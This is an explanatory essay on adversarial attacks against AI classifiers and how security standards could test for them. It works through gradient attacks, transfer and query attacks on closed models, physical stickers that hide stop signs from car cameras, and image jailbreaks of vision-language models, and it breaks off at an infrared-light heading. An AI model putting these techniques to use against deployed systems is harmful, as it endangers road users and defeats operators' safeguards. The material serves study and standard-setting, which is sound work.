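# Adversarial inputs to AI systems, and whether security standards should prescribe attack scenarios

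## What a crafted input is, and two ways to write a security standard

An adversarial input is one that somebody has crafted or chosen to make an AI system get it wrong. It may be a photograph with a few altered pixels, a stop sign with stickers on it that a car's camera reads as a different sign, or a web page with hidden instructions that an AI agent obeys. The last case is called prompt injection, where the model follows text as an instruction when it should treat it as data. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), researchers had found ways past the simple models in spam filters by 2004. In 2013, two groups independently found an effective way to construct adversarial inputs against neural networks.

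An adversarial example is an adversarial input made by slightly changing an ordinary input that the model handles correctly. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) applies the term to any input an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, but the narrower definition is more convenient. An evasion attack targets a finished model through its inputs. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency, compares it to an optical illusion for the algorithm. A poisoning attack corrupts the training data or a pre-trained component so that the finished model misbehaves.

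Regulators and standards bodies have to decide what a manufacturer must show before it sells a system that people may try to deceive in these ways. A security standard can list the attacks that the manufacturer must test against, or it can state how well the system must resist attack and let the manufacturer or an assessor choose the tests.

### How a classifier gets things wrong

Much of the research concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into classes. The model receives an image as a list of numbers, x, that record the brightness of each pixel in each colour. The model, f, computes a score for each class, such as "stop sign", "25 mph limit" or "no sign", and outputs the class with the highest score. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) writes a classifier as C: X → Y, a function from the set of possible inputs to a fixed set of classes. The classifier assigns a class to every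 possible list of pixel values, including lists that no camera would record in ordinary traffic.

To train the model, a developer collects images that people have labelled with the correct class, y, and chooses a loss, L(f(x), y), a number that is small when the correct class scores high and large when it does not. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine the scores, to lower the average loss. It finds the direction of each adjustment from the gradient, the list of slopes that measure how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes slightly. A gradient can also be computed for the image, by holding the parameters fixed and taking the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel. This second gradient shows which small changes to the image would raise the loss fastest, and many attack algorithms start from it.

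A classifier makes mistakes even when nobody is attacking it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that stop signs blow over in the wind, people wear shirts with road signs printed on them, and even the best detectors miss some ordinary signs, so designers of self-driving cars have to cope with missed signs anyway. Such accidents happen at some rate, which a tester can estimate from a large enough sample of ordinary images.

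An attacker searches for inputs that make a system fail, so random testing can miss the failures an attacker would find. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the arithmetic for a system that fails one time in a billion. A tester who tries a million random cases has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing even one failure. Someone who can find the failing input and present it at will can make the system fail every time.

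The difference shows in what one measures. Ordinary testing estimates the average loss over typical inputs. Carlini and colleagues give a common definition of robustness that puts a maximum inside the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')<\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right]$$

This quantity is the average, over many ordinary images x, of the highest loss that any altered image x′ within a distance ε of x can produce. D is the chosen measure of distance. One popular choice lets the attacker change every pixel, but none by more than ε. A few hundred or thousand samples are enough to estimate an ordinary average, but testers usually can't compute the maximum exactly, so they approximate it by attacking the model themselves. A weak attack underestimates the highest loss and makes the model look more robust than it is.

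### The threat model

The distance D and the limit ε are assumptions about what the attacker may do. A threat model is a full statement of such assumptions, covering what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini and colleagues regard it as part of the defence. They argue that without one, a claim of security tends to be either impossible to refute or trivially false. For instance, the claim that a camera resists all attacks is false because an attacker could smash it with a hammer.

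An attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of published attacks on cars from four manufacturers. It distinguishes hiding attacks, which make the system miss a real sign, from appearing attacks, which make it detect a sign that is not there.

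A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters. A black-box attacker has access only to its inputs and outputs. Vassilev and colleagues call the cases in between "gray-box", such as when an attacker knows the model's architecture but not its parameters. Black-box attacks are closer to what most outsiders could attempt. Wang and colleagues chose this setting because carmakers keep their software closed, so the team designed its stickers on publicly available models and then used them against the cars. Carlini and colleagues nonetheless advise testers to assume white-box knowledge, following Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. A system that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one with less, but the reverse isn't necessarily true.

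*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) explicitly distinguishes what an attacker can change from what the attacker knows. Someone may know every parameter of the sign reader but only be able to stick things on a sign. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers' abilities by how restricted they are. Under the strictest rule, the attacker is given an image and may alter it only in ways that no human could detect. A looser rule allows any visible change that preserves the content, as when a pirate crops a pay-per-view boxing match to get past a copyright filter. A still looser rule lets the attacker build an input from scratch, provided that it arouses no suspicion or carries some payload, such as working malware. The last category places no restrictions on the input.

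Gilmer and colleagues found that most of the defence papers they surveyed had adopted something close to the strict end, but they could not find a single compelling real case that required it. They point out that an attacker who wants cars to run a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. The same criticism applies to standards, since a test against invisible pixel changes may certify a product against an attacker who does not exist. Carlini and colleagues concede that the small-change model matches real threats poorly, but they defend its use because a system that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. On that view, passing the test is much less informative than failing it.

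An attack's success rate therefore means little without its threat model. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and vehicles, warns against comparing success rates across different attackers or objectives, because those rates measure different risks.

### What a standard is, and how it connects to the law

A standard is a technical document that a recognised body adopts for repeated use. Unlike a law, it is voluntary. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), which governs European standardisation, defines a standard as a specification "with which compliance is not compulsory". Under this definition, a standard may set a required level of performance, a test method, or both, so EU law on standards allows either way of writing a security requirement.

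A conformity assessment determines whether a product meets the requirements that apply to it. Depending on the law, the manufacturer or an independent body carries it out. Bezombes and colleagues describe how the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, required such an assessment before a high-risk AI system could be put on the market. They also caution that ISO 9001, on quality management, and ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, apply to an organisation and not to a particular system. A company that complies with both standards can therefore still sell a camera that a few stickers defeat.

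A harmonised standard is voluntary but tied to binding law. The European Commission asks a European standards organisation to write one to support a particular EU law. If the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Products that follow the standard then have a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume they meet those requirements. A manufacturer may ignore the standard but must then demonstrate compliance another way. The draft European standard prEN 18282, on the cybersecurity of AI systems, is a candidate to become a harmonised standard. Because the presumption gives companies a strong reason to follow a harmonised standard, the people who draft its tests largely determine what evidence of security companies will produce.

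### One stop sign, two clauses

As an example, a committee wants a clause on resistance to attack for a car's camera system, which must recognise stop signs and stop the car. The example is easy to picture, although in Europe such a car would in practice fall under vehicle-approval rules rather than a harmonised standard for AI. Both versions of the clause here are illustrations, not text from a real standard.

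> Illustration A. The manufacturer shall apply each of the four sticker patterns in the annex to a stop sign and present the sign to the system at 10, 20 and 40 metres, in daylight and at night under headlights, ten times in each combination. The system shall recognise the sign in at least 95% of presentations.

> Illustration B. The car shall stop on at least 99% of approaches to a stop sign altered by an attacker who has one month, €5,000 and black-box access to one car of the same model. The attacker can alter only the sign's surface and must leave it legible to a human driver. The manufacturer shall choose the tests and justify the choice.

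Clause A belongs to a prescribed-scenario standard, which lists the attack scenarios every system must face. Four patterns, three distances and two kinds of lighting make 24 combinations and 240 presentations, of which the system must get 228 right. That threshold is the acceptance criterion, the rule for deciding whether a result is a pass. Clause B belongs to a performance-based standard. It gives a threat model and a required result but doesn't specify any stickers. Its 1% applies to approaches to a sign that the attacker has altered as effectively as the threat model allows. Without the words about legibility, the attacker could paint the whole sign grey, and no camera system could comply.

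Writers on regulation distinguish the two kinds of standard differently. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, a performance standard specifies outcomes and leaves firms free to decide how to reach them. Clause A partly fits that description, because the manufacturer may build the recognition model however it likes but may not choose the tests.

The clauses also differ in that A counts presentations and B counts whole approaches, which can change whether a car passes. Wang and colleagues found that commercial systems commonly hold a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it, so an attack that hides a sign has to work every time the camera might detect it. If an attack hides the sign in 90% of images, and the car gets 20 independent chances to see it, the attack succeeds on only about 12% of approaches (0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times). Successive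 images from a moving car are not really independent, so this calculation shows only the direction of the effect. In the study's measurements, some attacks with success rates of roughly 50% to 90% by the older measures fell to 6.6% or less once Wang and colleagues took the memory into account. When they tested the cars themselves, 28 of the 30 combinations of attack, sign and vehicle had no effect, although some attacks worked every time against certain functions. A test that counts single images could therefore fail a car that almost always stops. A fake sign needs to fool the car only once during an approach, so the same test could pass a car that is often fooled. A committee could fix this by rewriting clause A to count approaches, and the clause would still prescribe scenarios.

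There are two other kinds of standard. A design standard dictates how to build the product, for instance by requiring a second sensor that checks the camera. A management-process standard requires the company to follow a procedure for finding, testing and recording risks, without fixing the design or the result. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) favours management regulation for AI, arguing that the technology is too varied and changes too quickly for uniform designs or performance tests. It makes an exception for narrow, well-defined tasks, such as a car's braking system. A stop-sign reader is about as narrow, but an agent that browses the web and sends e-mail is not, so an argument that holds for the stop-sign reader may well fail for the agent.

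A scenario-based test carries out a described attack. The description specifies the attacker, the state of the system, the manipulation and the condition that counts as failure. Clause A consists of such tests. A manufacturer under clause B would run them too, because a claim about physical attacks is hard to support without staging some. It would print stickers, drive towards signs and count the missed stops. The dispute is over whether the standard itself should prescribe the scenarios.

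Suppose a car passes its tests, and a month later a researcher publishes a fifth sticker pattern that hides the sign on half of all approaches. The car still conforms to clause A because it passed on all four patterns listed in the annex. Under clause B, if an attacker with the stated means could have produced the fifth pattern, the car does not conform and never did, even if the manufacturer's own results were good. But compliance with clause B is harder to check. An assessor can check compliance with clause A by repeating 240 presentations, whereas clause B requires the assessor to judge whether the manufacturer searched hard enough for a pattern that would make the car fail.

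Vehicle regulators have already faced a version of this choice in ordinary road safety, where nobody is attacking the car. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) describes conventional rules as a test procedure with a few conditions and pass criteria for those conditions only. Newer rules for driver assistance and automated driving set requirements across a range of operating conditions, do not limit the possible test cases, and let authorities retest cars already in production. According to the paper, testing with standard dummies has a weakness because a manufacturer can tune its system to react to the dummy, and the car may still not react to a pedestrian in different clothes.

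## How crafted inputs are computed and why models fall for them

An attack on a classifier starts from one image and a limit on how far the image may change. For an image x of class y, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|\le\epsilon,\;\; x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

Here n is the number of pixel values, each between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright), and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. This is the maximum from the definition of robustness above, for a single image. An attacker who wants a particular wrong class t minimises the loss for t instead. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) combines attack and defence in one calculation. The attacker changes the image to raise the loss, and the developer changes the model's parameters to lower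 the loss the attacker can reach. Training a model this way is called adversarial training.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had instead fixed the wrong class and looked for the smallest change that would produce it. An exact answer is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a general-purpose optimisation algorithm called L-BFGS. For every network and image they tried, they found a misclassified version of the image that was hard to tell from the original by eye. In one set, the network classified every altered photograph as an ostrich.

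### What each norm permits

A norm expresses the size of δ as a single number. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built attacks for three common norms. The L0 norm counts the pixels that differ, so a limit of 50 lets the attacker change any 50 pixels by any amount. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, so capping it at ε gives the popular limit mentioned above.

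Suppose a greyscale image has 10,000 pixels and the attacker changes each one by 0.01. The change has an L∞ norm of 0.01, an L0 norm of 10,000 and an L2 norm of 1 (0.01 times the square root of 10,000). Turning a single black pixel white also has an L2 norm of 1, but its L0 and L∞ norms are both 1. An L2 limit therefore allows both changes or neither, whereas an L∞ limit between 0.01 and 1 allows only the first, and an L0 limit between 1 and 10,000 allows only the second.

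Attacks can succeed within very small limits. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Carlini and Wagner needed to change an average of 48 of roughly 89,000 pixels to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Under the L∞ norm, they needed a change of about 0.004 per pixel, or one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image.

None of the three norms matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge, and a poorly chosen limit can make a test meaningless. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at an L∞ limit of 0.7. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier could have scored 70% against a competent attack.

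### Following the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method. The attacker computes the gradient for the image, one slope per pixel. Where the slope is positive, the attacker brightens the pixel by ε, and where it is negative, the attacker darkens it by ε:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big)$$

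If the loss were exactly linear in the pixels, each pixel would contribute separately, and the best attack under an L∞ limit would move every pixel as far as allowed in the direction that increases the loss, regardless of the size of its slope. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. With ε at 0.25, one neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change of that size is visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

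Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the slopes after each one. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the limit and repeats

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(k)}),y)\big)\Big)$$

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, pulls the image back inside the limit. For an L∞ limit the projection is simple. *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) writes it as clipping: if a step takes pixel i to the value a, the attacker replaces a with min(xᵢ + ε, max(xᵢ − ε, a)).

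With ε at 0.03 and α at 0.01, a pixel that starts at 0.50 reaches 0.53 after three upward steps. A fourth would bring it to 0.54, but the projection returns it to 0.53. If changes to the other pixels then turn the slope for this pixel negative, the next step lowers it to 0.52. The fast gradient sign method cannot make that correction because it uses only the slopes at the original image.

The extra steps matter most against a model that already has some resistance. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier on attacked images and then attacked it with ε at 0.3. The classifier got 95.6% of the digits right under the fast gradient sign method and 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD. When the attack used 100 steps and kept the best result from 20 random starts, accuracy fell to 89.3%. If a standard required only "a PGD test", the tester's choice of settings could change the measured accuracy by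 about four percentage points.

Mądry and colleagues also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The final losses were nearly the same every time, but the altered images were about as far apart as random points within the limit. They conjecture that no attack that relies only on gradients will do much better than PGD, though they concede that isolated points with higher loss may exist. One photograph can have an enormous number of harmful versions with little in common, so a standard that lists particular altered images will include almost none of them.

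### The smallest change that works

Carlini and Wagner returned to the search for the smallest change. Their L2 attack looks for a δ that minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot g(x+\delta),\qquad g(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} Z_i(x')-Z_t(x'),\,-\kappa\Big)$$

Zᵢ is the model's raw score for class i, and t is the wrong class the attacker wants. Suppose κ is 0, "stop sign" scores 9 and the target, "25 mph limit", scores 4. Then g is 5, and the algorithm changes pixels to close the gap. Once the target has the highest score, g stays at zero and only the first term has an effect, pulling the pixels back towards the original image. The algorithm therefore settles near the point where the model's answer changes. With a larger κ, it continues until the target leads by κ.

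The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If c is too small, the algorithm leaves the image almost unchanged and the attack fails. If c is too large, the algorithm finds a wrong answer but does little to keep the change small. Carlini and Wagner run the optimisation repeatedly, using a binary search to find the smallest c that works. To keep pixels between 0 and 1, they write each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies in that range, and search over w.

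They tested seven versions of g. The worst was the standard training loss, which most earlier work had used, and the best found changes about a third as large. On ImageNet, with a target class chosen at random, the L∞ version of their attack reached the target on all 1,000 test images, with an average limit of 0.006 on the change to any pixel value. The fast gradient sign method reached it on 2%. The defence called defensive distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded against it every time. None took more than a few minutes per image.

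A successful attack of this kind puts only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error, since a better search might find a closer one.

### Ten thousand small pushes

A linear classifier shows how changes too small to see can reverse an answer. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and answers "stop sign" if the total is positive:

$$s(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i + b$$

Suppose the image has 10,000 pixels, every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, and the unaltered image scores +2. The attacker darkens each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens each pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. Together, the 10,000 changes lower it by 5, from +2 to −3.

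Now suppose somebody tosses a coin for each pixel to decide whether to brighten or darken it by 0.01. About half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. A sum of n independent terms with random signs is typically about √n times the size of one term, here 100 × 0.0005 = 0.05, so the score stays close to 2. Random changes would have to be 40 times larger, 0.4 per pixel, for their typical effect to match the score.

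If the average size of a weight is m, the aligned changes shift the score by εmn, according to Goodfellow and colleagues, while random changes shift it by about εm√n. The aligned changes therefore have about √n times the effect, which is 10 times for an image of 100 pixels, 100 times for one of 10,000 and 1,000 times for one of a million. The result seems strange, perhaps because people have little experience of spaces with thousands of dimensions.

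Real classifiers show the same gap. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of those altered by the fast gradient sign method, which is the best possible L∞ attack on such a model. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise so heavy that the digits were barely readable, accuracy was still 51%. Their crafted changes, about one-sixteenth the size of that noise, reduced accuracy to zero.

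The arithmetic assumes that the weights stay the same wherever the image moves, as they do in a linear model. In a deep network the slopes change as the image moves, so 10,000 effects that each looked harmful at the start may not add up. The arithmetic also doesn't explain why training produces weights that respond to patterns people don't notice, or why networks trained separately make the same mistakes.

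### Is the network too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the calculation to carry over. Designers deliberately build them from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. A common part, the ReLU, passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Goodfellow and colleagues cited the success of their one-step attack as evidence. They also increased ε gradually along the attack direction and found that the class scores changed in straight segments and that the model gave wrong answers across a wide range of ε values. Carlini and Wagner later found that the target class's score rose almost linearly along the line from an image to its altered version, with a correlation above 0.9.

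*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) raises the main objection to the linear account. A ReLU network is exactly linear within small regions of the input space, and the paper's algorithm finds every point where a given line crosses from one region to the next. The path from an image to its adversarial version crossed many regions, typically more than a path of equal length in a random direction, whereas the linear account, taken literally, implies that both images lie in the same region. The slopes along the path differed from the slope at the start by more than 250% on average. Networks trained to resist attacks were more linear, with up to five times fewer crossings.

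Both sets of measurements can be right, because the loss can rise steadily overall while its gradient changes over short distances. Mądry and colleagues report that for small ε the loss is often linear enough for one step to do nearly as well as many, but that for larger ε some successful changes point against the initial gradient. Near-linearity explains quite well why attacks that need little computation succeed, but it is a much weaker explanation of why models are vulnerable in the first place.

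### Are the patterns real?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute models' vulnerability to the data. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature φ is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that the average of y·φ(x) over images x is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. Some features are useful but not robust, and ordinary training rewards a model for using them because the loss does not depend on whether a person could see them.

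For example, suppose a sign reader uses two independent measurements. "Shape" averages +1 for stop signs and −1 for other signs, with a standard deviation of 1. "Texture" averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Texture is more reliable because its averages lie two standard deviations from zero, while those for shape lie only one. If both measurements follow bell curves, the most accurate rule weights each by its mean divided by its variance, which gives 1 for shape and 40 for texture. A typical stop sign scores 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5. An attacker who shifts the texture by 0.2 lowers the score by 8, to −3, so the rule no longer identifies a stop sign. The same shift in shape lowers the score by only 0.2.

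To test the idea on real images, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They altered each training picture slightly so that a trained network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new training pictures looked mislabelled. The researchers trained a fresh network on them and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained normally.

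In a harsher second version, every class received one fixed wrong label, so all the dogs might be labelled "cat", for instance. Anything visible in the pictures now pointed to the wrong answer, yet the new network still got 43.7% right. On a restricted version of ImageNet, the score was 87.9% in the first version and 64.4% in the second. The tiny alterations must have carried information that holds for ordinary images too. In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures to contain mainly the features that an attack-resistant network used. Ordinary training on those pictures produced a fairly resistant network.

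There are several objections. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that carry no such information, and a network trained on them learns nothing useful about ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that useful, fragile features are one sufficient cause. Gabriel Goh found that a small part of the accuracy in the random-label experiment could come from visible features that had leaked into the new labels. The fixed-label version largely avoids that problem because its visible features point to the wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the features are useful, because the experiments extract them from networks trained with labels. If the features help only such networks, they may be shortcuts specific to that way of training.

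The experiments are still evidence against treating adversarial examples as a defect that a developer can patch. If a model's ordinary accuracy depends partly on fragile patterns, removing them may lower that accuracy. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, and it classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training.

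### Too little data, or too simple a boundary?

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues suggested instead that adversarial examples sit in rare "pockets" that do not appear in training, scattered among ordinary images as the rational numbers are among the reals. According to *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), this view lost support when later work found that the examples fill whole regions instead of isolated points.

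Szegedy and colleagues' own data had already counted against one version of this explanation, in which the pockets are accidents of a particular training sample. If they were, a network trained on other images should not share them. The researchers split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves and trained a network on each. Digits altered just enough to fool the first network fooled the second only 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for random noise of the same size. When they increased the size of the alterations from 0.06 to 0.1, the figure rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. Accidents of the sample therefore can't be the whole cause. Learning a resistant classifier may still take more data than learning an accurate one, a possibility Ilyas and colleagues leave open.

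Mądry and colleagues explain the problem geometrically. Each image is a point, surrounded by a small box that contains every altered version an attacker is allowed to make. A simple boundary may separate two sets of points but still cut through some of their boxes. A boundary that goes around every box has to be more complicated, and a small network may be unable to represent it. In their experiments, small networks trained on strong attacks assigned every image to the same class, although they could learn the ordinary task, while larger networks did better.

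Size alone doesn't make a network resistant, however. A digit classifier that reached 99.2% accuracy with ordinary training fell to 6.4% on inputs crafted with the fast gradient sign method. Adversarial training made a network of the same design resistant, so the original network was large enough to learn a better boundary even though ordinary training hadn't produced one.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer another possible explanation, based on how networks store features. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and changing one also changes others. In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that changing either the overlap or the resistance to attack changed the other. In a real image classifier, they showed only that adversarial training reduced the overlap,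 which leaves open whether overlap caused the vulnerability. Their explanation differs from that of Ilyas and colleagues by locating the problem inside the network, where overlap could create harmful directions that correspond to nothing useful in the data.

These explanations are compatible, but none yet lets an assessor predict from a model's design how well it will resist crafted inputs, so the assessor has to attack the model to find out.

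### Attacks from outside

All the methods so far need gradients, which an outsider doesn't have. An outsider can instead build or download a substitute model, attack it, and present the resulting input to the real target. An adversarial example transfers if it also fools the target. The attacker can train the substitute by sending the target many inputs and recording its answers, or use public models, as Wang and colleagues did for their tests on cars.

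Transfer can work well between similar models. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve digit classifiers that differed only in their random settings and combined their predictions. Examples made against one of the twelve fooled the combined classifier 87.9% of the time. Different models also tend to give the same wrong answer. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misread an altered digit, they gave the same wrong class in 84.6% of cases.

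Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to networks learning similar fragile patterns from similar data, so that a change that flips a pattern for one network flips it for the others. When they trained five network designs on their mislabelled pictures, the original network's adversarial examples transferred most often to the designs that learned most from those pictures.

The choice of substitute makes a large difference when the target has some resistance. The hardened CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 45.8% of pictures correctly when they attacked it directly with 20 steps of PGD, and 50.0% with 7 steps. Accuracy rose to 64.2% when they ran the 7-step attack on a separately trained copy and transferred the results. With a substitute that had only ordinary training, it was 86.0%, close to the 87.3% for unaltered pictures. A standard that supplied a ready-made set of attacked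 images would be a transfer test, so a model could pass it easily and still fail about half the time against an attacker who had the parameters.

Attackers can make transfer more likely by changing an input more than is needed to fool the substitute. A change that barely fools the substitute often fails on other models, as the split-digit experiment showed. Carlini and Wagner raised κ in their attack to get wrong answers with a wide margin, and those examples transferred from an undefended network to one protected by defensive distillation.

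For several years it was unclear how well attacks would transfer to large vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in text. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, reported success rates above 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, three commercial OpenAI models since replaced by newer ones. As substitutes for these models, they used public image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers summarising its content. At each step the attack crops a random part of the picture, enlarges it and alters the picture so that the crop's numbers move closer to those of a target picture. When the attack succeeds, the commercial model describes the target instead of what a person sees.

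An attacker who can change how a model describes an image can't necessarily change how the model behaves. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) optimised images to make models comply with harmful requests. They tested more than 40 openly available models and found that images that worked on the models they were optimised against had little or no effect on others. How serious a threat a transfer attack poses therefore depends on the attacker's goal as well as the models involved.

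The attacker can also query the target itself. If it returns scores, the attacker can raise one pixel slightly, then lower it, and estimate the slope from the two scores. For an image of 10,000 pixels, a single gradient takes 20,000 queries, and 40 steps of PGD would take 800,000. Practical attacks use fewer queries by changing many pixels at once in random directions and keeping the changes that help. If the target returns only its final answer, the attacker can start from an image it already gets wrong and move towards the original, checking at each step that the answer is still wrong. By halving the gap between the two images ten times, the attacker can find the point where the answer changes, with an error of less than a thousandth of the original gap.

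Vassilev and colleagues report that recent query attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Against an online service that answers once a second, 1,000 queries take about 17 minutes. Against the car in clause B, each query might mean printing a sticker and driving past a sign. At five minutes each, 1,000 attempts would take about 83 hours, which still fits within the attacker's month. A threat model that grants "black-box access" without specifying the number of queries omits the figure that largely determines what the attacker can do.

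## Altered objects and signals that fool cameras and other sensors

The attacks in the previous section change the numbers in an image file. Someone who wants to deceive a car's camera can rarely access that file, so they have to change a road sign, the light falling on it or the signal reaching a sensor. Few of the standard algorithms were designed for this. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) lists 50 well-known attack methods and marks only two as physical.

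*The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides a physical attack into steps. The attacker computes a pattern and prints or otherwise produces it, a camera captures it, and the model processes the resulting image. Printing alone would destroy many of the changes described so far, because a printer's colour errors easily exceed the single brightness step that was enough for Carlini and Wagner. Some attackers therefore add a "non-printability score" to the loss, which penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. Ji and colleagues note that physical attacks typically need much larger changes than digital ones.

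The view also changes as the car approaches. A sign that is 30 pixels wide at 40 metres is 120 pixels wide at 10 metres, so a sticker a tenth as wide as the sign grows from 3 pixels to 12. From the side, the sign looks narrower. Shadows and headlights alter its colours, the camera adjusts its exposure, and the software crops and resizes the picture before the model classifies it. A pattern computed to fool the model in one photograph may therefore fail in almost all others.

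### Averaging over many views

The usual remedy is expectation over transformation. The attacker looks for a single pattern δ that raises the average loss over many simulated views of the object:

$$\max_{\delta\in S}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[L\big(f(t(x+\delta)),y\big)\Big]$$

Here x is an image of the unaltered sign and S is the set of patterns the attacker can make, such as those that fit on two stickers. Each t is a random change of view (in tilt, size or brightness) drawn from the distribution T. The algorithm draws a batch of these, applies each one to the same altered sign and averages the losses. Tilting and resizing are simple mathematical operations, so an attacker with white-box access can trace the gradient back through them to the pattern.

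Suppose there are five possible views. One pattern raises the loss by 10 in the first view and not at all in the others, for an average of 2. Another raises it by 3 in all five. The second pattern has the higher average, but an attacker who optimised for the first view alone would choose the first.

The attacker has to decide which views to simulate. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) based theirs on the geometry of ordinary roads, with a sign about 2 metres up and a camera about 1.5 metres up. They simulated perspective changes of up to 35 degrees, sign tilts of up to 6 degrees, lightness changes of up to 20%, pattern misalignments of up to five pixels, and motion blur. The smallest simulated sign was 18 pixels across. They left out less plausible views because too much variety makes it hard to find any pattern that works.

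The pattern can work well on average and still fail along a stretch of road. This weakness matters a great deal for real cars.

### Stickers and patches

A patch attack alters only one part of an object but can alter that part in almost any way. The best-known early demonstration came from Eykholt and colleagues, whom Ji and colleagues credit with the first study of how well traffic-sign classifiers resist attack. Eykholt's team modelled the physical conditions a pattern would have to work under, searched for the pattern that caused the most errors, and misled the classifier by putting that pattern on signs as black-and-white stickers.

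In 2018 the team extended the method, known as RP2, to object detectors, which find a sign in a scene as well as classify it. According to Wang and colleagues, the reported success rate for hiding a stop sign was 63.5% against the model used to design the pattern and 18.9% against other models. The early results were therefore much weaker evidence about unfamiliar systems than about those the researchers had access to.

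Stickers on road signs must also go unnoticed, possibly for weeks. Many patches cover the sign's number or symbol, where drivers look. Ji and colleagues instead placed theirs along the sign's edge and trained a generator to match the surrounding colours and textures. They report success rates of up to 90% on research models.

### Infrared light

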